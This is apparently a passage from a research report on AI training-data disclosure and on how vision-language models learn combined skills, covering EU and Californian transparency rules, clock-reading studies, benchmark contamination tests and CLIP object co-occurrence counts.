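By one measure, disclosure has become worse across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual report from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Some of the fall may come from a harder test and a different set of companies, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also gives a concrete example of decline: Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The best clue to what Llama 3.2 was trained to do, a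 line about rendering question-answer datasets as images, came from that kind of report.

The index is an imperfect guide to how much a company discloses about what its models were trained on. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of the same project, gives Alibaba 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. The scorers assessed the report on Qwen3, a text model, which lists the subjects the data cover and a total of 36 trillion tokens. Yet Alibaba has also published a fairly useful account of what its vision-language model Qwen3-VL was trained to do.

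### What the law asks for

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* covers, among other things, the types of content in the training data, a size range for each, the large public datasets used, and the use of licensed, crawled, user and synthetic data. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* that the Commission regards this information as a minimum and encourages providers to add more. Providers must publish the summary by the time they place a model on the European market, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026.

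Compliance has been patchy. When enforcement began, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and judged most too vague to act on (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). They found that most providers that named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where training differed.

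By early December, AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and a preliminary list of 46 models without one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro's received C+ and C, and Claude Opus 5's received C and D+. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, received A and A+.

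Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in the comparisons described earlier, are both on the list of missing summaries. OpenAI did file a summary for the related GPT-5.6 Luna, which might legally be enough if Sol is built on Luna. Alibaba does not appear on the tracker, either among the filings or the missing models, although several other Chinese companies have now filed.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover the sources of the data, a rough number of data points, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels. This is more relevant to the question than anything in the European template, because the same picture can be labelled with a transcription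 or a worked solution. But the law requires only a summary, and a developer might well satisfy it by describing both labels as "text".

### Whether a perfect filing would answer the question

Suppose two companies fill in the European template completely and honestly. The first trained its model on a million pictures of equations with worked solutions. The second used a million pictures of equations with transcriptions, plus a large amount of algebra as text. Both would tick the same size ranges and could describe their images as documents and mathematical material. If both had generated the pictures themselves, they would also report the same kind of source. The two filings could therefore match word for word, even though only the first model was trained to solve equations in pictures.

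The template was never meant to separate these cases. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data. A photographer needs to know whether a company copied a photograph, but a researcher tracing an ability also needs to know what answer the model learned to give for that photograph. The AI Accountability Lab's grades follow the law's purpose, so even a filing graded A+ may not settle a question about skills.

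The list of large public datasets is the field most likely to help. If a company named FineVision there, anyone could download it, find the worked solutions to pictured mathematics problems, and conclude that the model had probably trained on the combination. But a filing could not show that a model had not trained on the combination, because companies describe their private, licensed and synthetic data only in general terms. Anthropic names Common Crawl for Claude Opus 5 and otherwise refers to "specialized datasets" on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites that host an enormous range of data.

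A developer would have to add very little to the template. It could count the training images that contain a written problem, and report how many have answers that copy the text and how many have answers that solve the problem. An outsider would learn more about the photographed equation from those two numbers than from all the other fields in the template. The counts would have to include problems used in reinforcement learning, and the developer would have to explain how it counted.

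### Reasons for withholding the data

Developers have real reasons not to publish all their training data, some of which concern other people's rights. Anthropic states in its filing that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users allow it, but few of those users would expect to find their conversations in a public download. Contracts may also forbid developers from sharing licensed images. The European rules partly allow for this by requiring less detail about licensed data than about other sources.

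Competition gives developers a reason to withhold summaries of their training data as well as the data itself, because a rival that knew the proportions of every kind of data could skip years of trial and error. Qwen3-VL's developers published the number of their exercises anyway. That could mean the number reveals little without the exercises, or that Alibaba was less worried about rivals in 2025 than when it closed Qwen4-Max.

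Protecting tests is another reason to publish less. If a developer publishes its private test questions, or training problems written to resemble them, later models can easily train on them, by accident or on purpose, and scores on those tests would then mean less. But the same concern can justify publishing more, because outsiders can't check whether a model trained on public test questions unless somebody searches its training data.

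Open Future (2024), in a paper on what the European template should contain, accepts that privacy, data protection and copyright prevent developers from sharing all their data. It argues that the same concerns make transparency about the data necessary, and that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse. The distinction between the data and facts about the data matters even more for tracing abilities. Privacy and copyright are good reasons to withhold a photograph of somebody's homework, but not to withhold the number of such photographs, which identifies nobody and copies nothing. Competition is the only strong reason to hide the number, and giving a range, such as "between 1 and 10 million", would probably address most of that concern.

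### What auditors could do instead

An auditor with confidential access to the training data could answer questions that no public summary covers. In the lightest form of audit, the auditor writes a search, and the developer runs it and returns only totals. No image leaves the company, and the public learns whether the combination appeared in the training data and roughly how often. The auditor would have to trust that the developer searched all the data. In a stronger form, the auditor works inside the company's systems, reads examples and publishes conclusions that both sides have checked for private material.

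Reading random examples would not be enough at this scale. By the calculation used for PixMo, if 3,000 random examples include no pictured problems, such problems could still make up to 0.1% of the collection. In a collection of a billion images, that is a million problems, which would be plenty to train on. An auditor would first need to narrow the search, for example to images whose answers contain a calculation. If that left 5 million images, finding no pictured problems in a random sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 5,000 among them. The filter could miss some pictured problems, so the auditor would also need to test it on known ones.

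Checking whether a developer trained on a private exam requires comparing the exam with the training data, so it matters who runs the search. If the auditor sends the questions to the developer, they are no longer private. The auditor can keep the questions by searching an index that the developer provides, but the developer then has to trust an outsider with far more information about its data than a total.

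Access would also allow experiments. Retraining a frontier model without its pictured exercises would cost too much for an audit, but developers routinely train small models to compare data mixtures, as the Molmo and Idefics2 teams did. An auditor could ask for two small models, one trained with the exercises and one without, and measure the composition gap in each. The result might not carry over exactly to the large model, but it would be better evidence about causes than any count of training examples, because a dataset can contain millions of examples that made little difference.

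An auditor could not recover some of the training history. Anthropic reports that other AI models, including vision-language models, supplied part of Claude Opus 5's synthetic data. This data carries the same risk of containing reworded test questions as the synthetic data in open collections. An audit of *Qwen3.8-Omni* would have to cover the specialist models that wrote its fine-tuning examples, as well as Qwen3.5, for the encoder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts during training, and the developer may not keep them. An auditor could still ask for the problems and the scoring rule, which would be enough to show whether the model was rewarded for solving equations in pictures.

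## Reading analogue clocks: an ability that followed the data, and tests that alter the item

Researchers can still test a model when nobody outside the company can search its training data. Analogue clocks are convenient for this because a program can draw any number of them, in any style and showing any time. Several teams have also trained models on clocks and measured what changed, so part of the evidence about how models learn to read them doesn't depend on what developers disclose.

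### The steps in reading a clock

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*, divide the task into locating the clock, identifying its hands, interpreting their geometry and converting the angles into a time. Measured in degrees clockwise from 12, the hands of a clock that shows h hours and m minutes point to

θ(hour) = 30h + m/2 and θ(minute) = 6m.

At 7:45, the hour hand is at 232.5 degrees and the minute hand is at 270. Reading the clock means running the formulas backwards. Dividing 270 by 6 gives 45 minutes, and the hour is 7 because the hour hand lies between 7 (210 degrees) and 8 (240 degrees). Someone who mixes up the hands will read about 9:39. A careful reader could catch that mistake, because at 9:39 the hour hand would be almost 20 degrees further round. The mistake is much harder to catch at 3:00, because mixing up the hands gives 12:15, when the hour hand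 would be only 7.5 degrees further round.

Reading an analogue clock looks like a clear case for skill composition. Vision-language models can recognise a clock, and their language models know that the minute hand moves six degrees per minute and can divide by six. But they may not be able to judge the angles of the hands, because captions rarely describe angles. A model that can't judge angles will misread clocks however well it combines its other skills.

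In *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, the blogger synthsentience (2026) ran a small set of tests on two Claude models to find the step that fails. One test used a pointer on a half-circle of letters spaced ten degrees apart. Opus 4.7 named the right letter in all 185 trials when the pointer reached the letters, but in only 51% when the pointer was three-quarters as long. Most hour hands also stop short of the numerals. When the hour hand was red, the minute hand was blue and the prompt explained the colours, the models almost stopped confusing the hands but still read 7:45 as 8:45. They could explain the correct rule for reading the hour. Adding the rule to the prompt fixed some of these errors but made both models read 1:15 as 12:15.

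The blogger wrote the post with an AI and used only ten clock times for the tests with two hands, so the percentages deserve little weight. But the design is sound. Like oracle inference, it helps the model with one step and measures the errors that remain. In these tests, the model made errors at every step.

### Molmo's rendered clocks

Molmo's developers trained it directly on clock reading. Deitke and colleagues rendered 826,000 examples for the PixMo-Clocks dataset, using about 50 watch bodies and 160,000 watch faces set to random times. A twelve-hour dial can show only 720 different times at one-minute precision, so each time would appear more than a thousand times on average. Because the dataset was so large, the developers reduced its share of fine-tuning.

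In late 2024, Molmo scored between 64% and 68% on clocks from outside its training data. The best other general model scored 9.1%, and a specialised clock reader scored 78.9%. Molmo had learned from drawings of watches and could apply what it learned to other clocks. Memorised pictures can't explain this result, so clock reading is a skill in the sense used earlier.

The other models' low scores are harder to interpret. Those models could very probably recognise a clock, state the rule and do the arithmetic, so these skills together were not enough. The models may have combined their skills badly, or they may have had no usable skill in judging angles. In either case, Molmo gained an ability from the rendered clocks that its competitors had not gained from the usual mixture of web images and questions.

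Ordinary web images may even bias models toward answering 10:10, the time advertisers usually set on watches. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for 73% of the real clock images. Image generators also favour 10:10. When Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues asked the generator Flux.2 for clocks at many different times, 48% of the readable clocks it drew showed 10:10 (*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, 2026).

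### GPT-4.1 on ordinary and altered clocks

In May 2025, Fu, González and colleagues reported in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that an early version of GPT-4o could not read their computer-drawn clocks. After they fine-tuned it on some of these clocks, it read new ones from the same set fairly accurately. The newer GPT-4.1 could read them without fine-tuning.

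The researchers then drew two altered sets of clocks. One had distorted dials, like the melting clocks in Salvador Dalí's paintings, and the other had thinner hands with arrowheads. They tested GPT-4.1 on clocks showing 150 random times, before and after fine-tuning it. These are its mean errors in seconds.

| Clocks | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 | 34 | 85% |
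| Distorted dial | 1,381 | 784 | 43% |
| Altered hands | 3,727 | 2,894 | 22% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was off by about four minutes on ordinary clocks and by about an hour on clocks with altered hands. Fu and colleagues conclude that it had memorised patterns from its training data instead of learning to tell the time.

The researchers' own analysis suggests a narrower problem, confusion between the hands. Among the clocks with altered hands, the model mixed up the hands on 45 and told them apart on 99, and the researchers left out six unclear cases. The mean error was 10,089 seconds in the first group and 882 seconds in the second, so the 45 confused readings produced about 84% of the total error. The researchers suspect that the model relied too much on thickness to tell the hands apart. A model that uses this cue, which works on most clocks, has learned a method with a weakness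 rather than memorized particular pictures.

Another test shows that the altered hands were not much harder to see. Fu and colleagues drew clocks with only an hour hand and asked the model which of the 60 tick marks the hand pointed to. The mean error was 6.5 degrees with ordinary hands and 8.1 with altered ones. On complete clocks, however, the mean error was nearly four times as large with altered hands as with ordinary ones, even when the model had told the hands apart. The model could use one skill well enough in isolation but did worse when the whole task became unfamiliar, as would be expected if it had difficulty combining skills.

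Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 300 examples of each of the three types of clock, so it had practised on distorted dials and altered hands before the second test. The remaining errors show that 300 examples of each were too few to correct how the model identified the hands. Fu and colleagues write that the model struggles to transfer what it learned to other types of clocks, which wrongly suggests that they fine-tuned it on ordinary clocks only. Measuring transfer would require doing that and then testing the model on the altered clocks.

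Fu and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 could read their ordinary clocks "probably because more examples of clocks have been included" in its original training. They infer this from the model's ability and cannot check it, since OpenAI hasn't released the training data. Their experiment with GPT-4o makes the guess reasonable, because it shows that training on clock examples is enough to produce such an improvement. But a sharper image encoder or training on other kinds of dial might also have produced it.

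### What more clock data did

Choi and colleagues ran a stronger test of the effect of training data by training the same models on different datasets. Their own dataset, TickTockVQA, has 12,483 photographs containing clocks, of which they set aside 5,247 for testing. They counted an answer as correct if the hour was right and the minutes were within two of the true value. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

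| Training on clocks | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 6.04 |
| 100,000 clocks drawn by a program | 22.09 | 16.12 |
| 100,000 clocks made by an image generator | 23.04 | 14.75 |
| 7,236 photographs | 45.78 | 20.34 |
| Photographs, then training against swapped hands | 46.22 | 23.06 |

Synthetic clocks helped both models read real ones, as they had with Molmo. A much smaller set of photographs helped more, probably because it included odd angles, poor light and cluttered backgrounds. Llama started lower than Qwen but finished with twice its accuracy after training on the same photographs, so we couldn't tell how well a model reads clocks even if we knew what clock data it trained on.

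In the last stage, the researchers trained each model to prefer the right time to a wrong one. The wrong time was either the model's own mistake or, where the model was nearly right, the time given by swapping the hands. This added less than three points to accuracy. When the researchers counted swapped readings as correct, the accuracy of the Llama model trained on photographs rose from 45.78% to 48.10%. Confusing the hands was the main problem on Fu and colleagues' clocks with arrowheads, but it explains few of Llama's remaining failures on photographs.

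Targeted training can also let a small model match a far larger one. In 2026, the developer Hayder Tirmazi, who publishes as jadidbourbaki, released *time-wizard*, a model with 450 million parameters. He fine-tuned it on 2,796 photographs of clocks, which took 142 seconds on one processor. On 200 other photographs from the same collection, it was within a minute of the right time on 59.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 61.5%, a difference well within chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 managed 21.5% and Claude Opus 5 managed 15.5%. Opus 5 was wrong by an average of 141 minutes, compared with 180 for random guessing.

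All three large models ran at their highest reasoning setting. They described the hands, estimated the angles, checked which hand was longer and verified the arithmetic, using thousands of tokens per clock. This is skill composition written out step by step, and it mostly failed for the Claude models. Tirmazi's model gives the time without writing any reasoning. It had an advantage because it was trained on photographs from the same collection, but the comparison still shows how little strong general reasoning helps a model that can't judge the angles.

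### Clocks and other dials in newer models

The longest record of progress comes from ClockBench, a test that Alek Safar launched in September 2025. Models must read a clock or recognise that its hands show an impossible time. Further questions require them to add or subtract time, rotate a hand or convert to another time zone. At launch, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a top score of 50.1%. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7% by mid-September 2026, compared with 90.7% for people.

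Some of this change came from revisions to the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.9% on a later leaderboard, and the human score has moved from 89.1% to 90.7%, presumably because Safar reran and expanded the benchmark. These shifts are small compared with the increase in the top score, so most of that increase must come from better models.

Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because anyone can generate labelled clocks, and the benchmark gave developers a reason to do so. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that scores rose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card lists broad training sources, such as public information from the internet, which could include any number of clocks. Better general vision or better reasoning would also raise scores, although the models that reasoned longest did badly on the older leaderboard. Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% in its instruction-tuned version and 14.4% in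 its reasoning version.

Comparing clocks with other dials could distinguish between these explanations. Better general vision should help a model read both clocks and pressure gauges, so if a new model reads clocks well and gauges badly, its developers have probably trained it on clocks. The FlagEval Team's MeasureBench covers 26 types of instrument, including clocks, gauges, rulers and water meters. In October 2025, the best of 18 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real images correctly. It gave the right unit 96% of the time but the right number 31% of the time, and it read 80% of digital displays correctly but 32% of dials.

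These results suggest that the missing skill was judging where a pointer stands on a scale. The models recognised the instruments and could read the print on them. A larger language model didn't help with real images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14.6% on them, and the 72-billion-parameter version, which has an image encoder of the same size, scored 14.5%. But the larger version did much better on the rendered exam questions.

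Those models are now more than a year old. In *Lost in Motion* (April 2026), Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and two related models videos of moving gauges and found that the models had only a limited ability to follow the needles. Video adds its own difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the same models would fail on photographs of gauges. To check whether clocks are a special case, researchers would have to test one model on still images of clocks and gauges with equally fine scales. This needs only ordinary access to the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol would be a good candidate.

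Güzelant and colleagues came across another useful comparison while working on something else. They trained an image generator to draw clocks at a requested time, then had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised clock reader check the pictures. The table gives, for each of the three, the percentage of pictures in which it read both hands as being within six degrees of the requested position.

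| Reader | Quarter-hours, such as 7:15 | Times off the five-minute marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 46.7 |
| Specialised reader | 77.7 | 77.6 |

Some of the disagreements come from the generator's errors, so these figures do not measure the readers' accuracy. But the specialised reader's score was nearly the same for quarter-hours and other times, which suggests that the generator drew both equally well and the two general models were worse at reading the other times. Perhaps they had trained on more clocks showing quarter-hours. They may also have rounded the minute hand to the nearest numeral, which is always right at a quarter-hour but would be more than six degrees out in about half of the other cases. Either way, their skill was less general than their scores on quarter-hours suggest.

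### Altering the picture so that the answer changes

Each of these comparisons changes something about an item but keeps the task the same. This method can also expose memorised test questions, because a model that has memorised an answer may keep giving it after the picture changes. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test vision-language models for memorisation. Its "semantic perturbations" are small changes to a picture that alter what it means.

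One of their questions asks for the speed limit on a road. The sign in the original photograph shows 35. A program picks a different answer at random, here 45, and asks GPT-4o to describe in detail how the picture would look if that answer were right. An image generator then redraws the scene from this description. A map of the original's edges keeps the layout the same, so the new picture shows nearly the same road with a different sign.

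Because image generators make mistakes, the researchers discarded every altered picture that did not clearly support one answer. This left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar, a broader set. They then compared each model's accuracy on the original and altered versions of the remaining questions, and flagged a model as contaminated if it scored lower on the altered versions.

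To check whether the test works, Park and colleagues contaminated models on purpose by fine-tuning them on the benchmark questions. The table gives some of their MMStar results in per cent.

| Model | Passes through the test questions | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5-7B | None | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| LLaVA 1.5-7B | One | 41.82 | 33.33 | −8.49 |
| LLaVA 1.5-7B | Three | 50.71 | 36.97 | −13.74 |
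| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | One | 89.90 | 60.40 | −29.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three | 98.99 | 55.96 | −43.03 |

The clean models did better on the altered questions than on the originals, often because the generator had made the important detail larger or clearer. The contaminated models did worse on the altered questions, and the gap was larger after three passes than after one. After three passes, Qwen2-VL-7B answered almost every original question correctly but scored lower on the altered pictures than it had before this training.

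Other methods missed some of these models. One method checks whether a model can answer without the picture, on the theory that a model that has memorised the questions won't need it. The LLaVA model with three passes scored 8.69% without pictures, lower than the clean model's 19.39%, so this check would not have flagged it.

Semantic perturbation also detected models that had trained on reworded questions, which a search for matching text would probably miss. LLaVA 1.5-7B, trained for three passes on paraphrased RealWorldQA questions with a less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning, scored 59.09% on the originals and 38.86% on the altered versions. The effect also appeared without generated images, when Park and colleagues trained models on one photograph from each of many real pairs and tested them on the other. After three passes, LLaVA scored 98.63% on the photographs it had trained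 on and 53.05% on their partners, whereas the clean model scored about 66% on both.

The evidence is weaker for contamination that happens once in a large training run, which is probably the more common kind. The researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture for one pass. It scored 51.82% on the original questions and 50.00% on the altered ones, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The model was flagged because the method counts any drop as a sign of contamination, but a drop that small could easily be chance. Contamination also apparently didn't inflate the model's original score, which was no higher than the clean model's 52.05%.

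A threshold of zero can also let a contaminated model pass. Clean LLaVA gained 31 points on the altered MMStar questions, so a model that had memorised a few of the originals could still gain 15 or 20. Comparing it with a similar clean model would reveal the shortfall, but Park and colleagues designed the test to work without one because outsiders checking a closed model usually have no clean version of it.

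### Memorised items and trained tasks

Park and colleagues define contamination by how often a test item itself appears in training, so a million photographs of other speed-limit signs would not count. A model trained on those photographs should read the original sign and the altered one equally well, and the test would correctly classify it as uncontaminated. But this result doesn't show whether the model combined reading and knowledge of road rules for the first time or had already practised combining them on other speed-limit signs.

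Molmo would pass the same kind of test on clocks. If someone redrew a test clock to show a different time, Molmo should read the new time correctly about as often as the old one, because its training clocks showed random times. That result would rule out memorised test pictures as the source of its ability, but the ability would still come from training on 826,000 clocks.

Different alterations test for different training histories. The table shows the results we expect in simple cases when the time on the clock also changes.

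| Source of the ability | Same style of clock | Unusual hands or dial | New rule for telling the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Training on ordinary clocks | Succeeds | May fail | Probably fails |
| Training on very varied clocks | Succeeds | Succeeds | Probably fails |
| Combining separate skills | Succeeds | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |

GPT-4.1's results fit the second row best. It read random times on ordinary clocks, which memorised pictures can't explain, and did much worse with altered hands. But a model that combined separate skills and recognised the hour hand by its thickness would have done much the same, so the results don't settle how GPT-4.1 learned to read clocks. Unusual clocks can also be harder to read, which is why controls such as the single-hand test matter. Varied test sets help too. *Clock and Calendar Understanding Challenges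 in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Saxena, Gema and Minervini, included black dials, Roman numerals, arrow-shaped hands and clocks without a second hand. But if a developer trains a model on all of those styles, its success on them shows only that the training was broad.

The last column comes closest to testing composition. Suppose the dial had ten hours of 60 minutes each, and the prompt explained this. Each hour would then cover 36 degrees instead of 30, while the minute hand would work as usual. A model that can judge angles and follow a stated rule should be able to read this clock, and practice on ordinary clocks would not give it the answer. Developers also have little reason to train on ten-hour clocks, though a published benchmark might change that. Mirrored clocks, whose hands run backwards, would serve a similar purpose, but TickTockVQA contains only 18 of them.

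Failure on the ten-hour dial would be harder to interpret than success. A model trained on many ordinary clocks might still apply the twelve-hour rule, as models often fall back on what they have memorised when a picture contradicts it. Researchers could check for this by typing the two angles into the prompt and asking for the time under the new rule. A model that answers correctly from the angles but not from the picture can follow the rule, so it must be failing either to judge the angles or to use the two skills together.

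## Object pairs in CLIP's training data: counting which combinations were seen

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a ten-hour clock appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. Researchers can check this for some other models if the combination is simple enough, such as a cat and a piano in one picture. Most of this work concerns CLIP. Molmo and LLaVA both use CLIP image encoders, so combinations that CLIP handles badly may cause trouble for them too.

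### How CLIP learns, and why outsiders can search its data

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. In training, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, CLIP receives a batch of N pictures and their N captions and has to pick the N true pairs out of N × N possible ones. The probability it gives to caption j for picture i is

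P(caption j | picture i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / T),

where sᵢⱼ is their similarity and T controls how strongly the closest match dominates. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture, and of the true picture for each caption. A batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement, so recognising the objects is probably enough to find the right caption most of the time.

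To classify a photograph with CLIP, researchers give the model a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the label whose caption is most similar to the photograph.

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the company searched for text that matched about 500,000 queries, kept up to 20,000 pairs for each, and never released the dataset. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues published a substitute of the same size in *LAION-400M* (2021), with an index for finding similar items. Other groups have trained CLIP models on LAION-400M and on smaller public datasets such as CC-3M, CC-12M and YFCC-15M, so anyone can count which object combinations appeared in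 those models' training data.

LAION-400M excludes pairs whose picture and text OpenAI's CLIP scored as too dissimilar, so it isn't a neutral sample of the web. If that model was poor at matching unusual combinations to their captions, the filter will have removed some of them.

### Objects seen apart but never together

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used these public sets to find test items whose objects appeared in CLIP's training data separately but never together. They adapted a procedure from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), which had counted single concepts. They started with 945 nouns that occur in the captions of two standard test sets, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. They counted a training example as containing an object only if the noun was in the caption and RAM++, an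 image-tagging model, also detected the object in the picture.

Let f(o) be the number of training examples that contain object o. For a test item x with several objects, the co-occurrence count is the number of training examples d that contain them all:

f∩(x) = |{d : every object in x is in d}|.

The item is an unseen combination if f∩(x) = 0 and f(o) > 0 for every object in it. This is the definition of an unseen combination given at the start of the report, with objects in place of skills. To predict how well CLIP would do on an item with n objects, the researchers took the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

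f_avg(x) = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose a training set has a million examples, with cats in 8,000 of them, pianos in 1,000 and umbrellas in 1,000. Cats and pianos appear together in 24 examples, cats and umbrellas in two, and pianos and umbrellas in one. No example has all three, so a test picture of a cat on a piano under an umbrella is an unseen combination. The geometric mean of the three objects' frequencies is (8,000 × 1,000 × 1,000)^(1/3) = 2,000. Another thousand examples with pianos would raise it to about 2,520, but another thousand with cats would raise it only to about 2,080, because that is a smaller proportional increase for cats.

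The choice of the geometric mean rests on the assumption that CLIP looks for each object independently. Its chance of finding the right picture would then be the product of its chances for the separate objects. The calculation for Molmo's counting multiplied the accuracies of two steps for the same reason.

In the retrieval test, a model was given a caption and had to rank the matching picture among the ten most similar in the test set. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, from pictures to captions. The table gives the percentage of test items that were combinations unseen in each training set. The researchers included SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated pictures, as a control.

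| Training set | Unseen, from caption to picture | Unseen, from picture to caption |
|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 44.4 | 97.8 |
| CC-12M | 31.2 | 95.8 |
| YFCC-15M | 22.1 | 89.6 |
| SynthCI-30M | 35.8 | 96.7 |
| LAION-400M | 17.3 | 89.0 |

The models matched captions to pictures about as well for unseen combinations as for seen ones, but were slightly worse on unseen combinations when matching pictures to captions. In both directions, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the average frequency of the objects, for every training set and type of image encoder, until the best models approached a perfect score. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns each object separately and can recombine them, even though objects often appear together in the training data.

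This is some of the most direct evidence of composition, because the researchers checked the training data for the combination instead of guessing from a report. However, the task was easy, because a model can put the right picture in the top ten by recognising the cat and the piano, or perhaps only the piano if few other pictures in the test set have one.

Ma, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *CREPE*, had already pointed out this weakness of ordinary retrieval. If only one caption in the set mentions both a plant and a television, finding it shows little understanding of the scene. Their test adds wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail, such as "a grill underneath the porch" for a grill on top of it. They also searched the training captions for combinations of objects, attributes and relations. They then divided the test into items whose combinations had all occurred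 in training and items with at least one new combination of familiar parts.

With these harder alternatives, accuracy fell on the new combinations. The largest drop for a model trained on LAION-400M was 9.4 percentage points, and models trained on the smaller sets dropped by 3 to 6. When each wrong caption contained two errors and was longer than the right one, the difference nearly disappeared. The drop in accuracy on unseen combinations evidently depends on how much of the combination a model has to use to answer.

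### Pairs that are rare but not absent

A rule that separates a count of zero from any other count treats a pair that occurred once in 400 million examples as seen. A model can't have learned much from that one example, so such pairs make the seen group look more like the unseen one. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, avoided the cutoff by measuring how common each pair was relative to chance. Their measure is pointwise mutual information,

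PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))],

where p is the share of captions that contain a word or a pair of words. In the invented training set, chance alone would put cats and pianos together in 8,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 8 examples. They occur together in 24, three times as many, so their PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. Cats and umbrellas occur together in two examples instead of the expected eight, so theirs is about −1.4.

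Qu and Xie used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions, including pairs that never appear together there. One word in each pair named an object class from ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to identify that object. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of pictures whose word pairs had the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Since PMI corrects for how common each word is, rare objects can't explain the difference. With a much larger model, the gap fell only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

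The generator may draw odd pairs badly, which would make them harder for any model. To avoid this problem, the researchers took real ImageNet photographs and pasted in a picture of a second object, at most a tenth the size of the original. Accuracy still differed by 10 points between likely and unlikely pairs. Training CLIP on such edited photographs cut the difference to 1 point on new edited photographs but barely changed the results on the generated pictures. The model may have learned only to ignore pasted objects.

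These results qualify the conclusion that CLIP recognises each object independently. If it did, a broom shouldn't be harder to recognise beside an object it rarely appears with, such as a piano. Retrieval may hide this effect because a caption that mentions both objects narrows the search, whereas in classification the piano is only a distraction.

The effect also appears in models that answer questions. Qu and Xie built a version of LLaVA on a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M. Its accuracy was 15 points higher on questions with the highest PMI than on those with the lowest, both for open-ended questions about photographs and for questions that require reading text in them. The ordinary LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's encoder, showed gaps of 13 and 10 points using the same LAION counts. Public data can therefore help estimate how common a combination was in a closed collection also drawn from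 the web, though it can't show that a particular pair was absent.

### Binding attributes to objects

A picture of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red ball. To tell them apart, a model has to link each colour to the right shape, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) calls binding.

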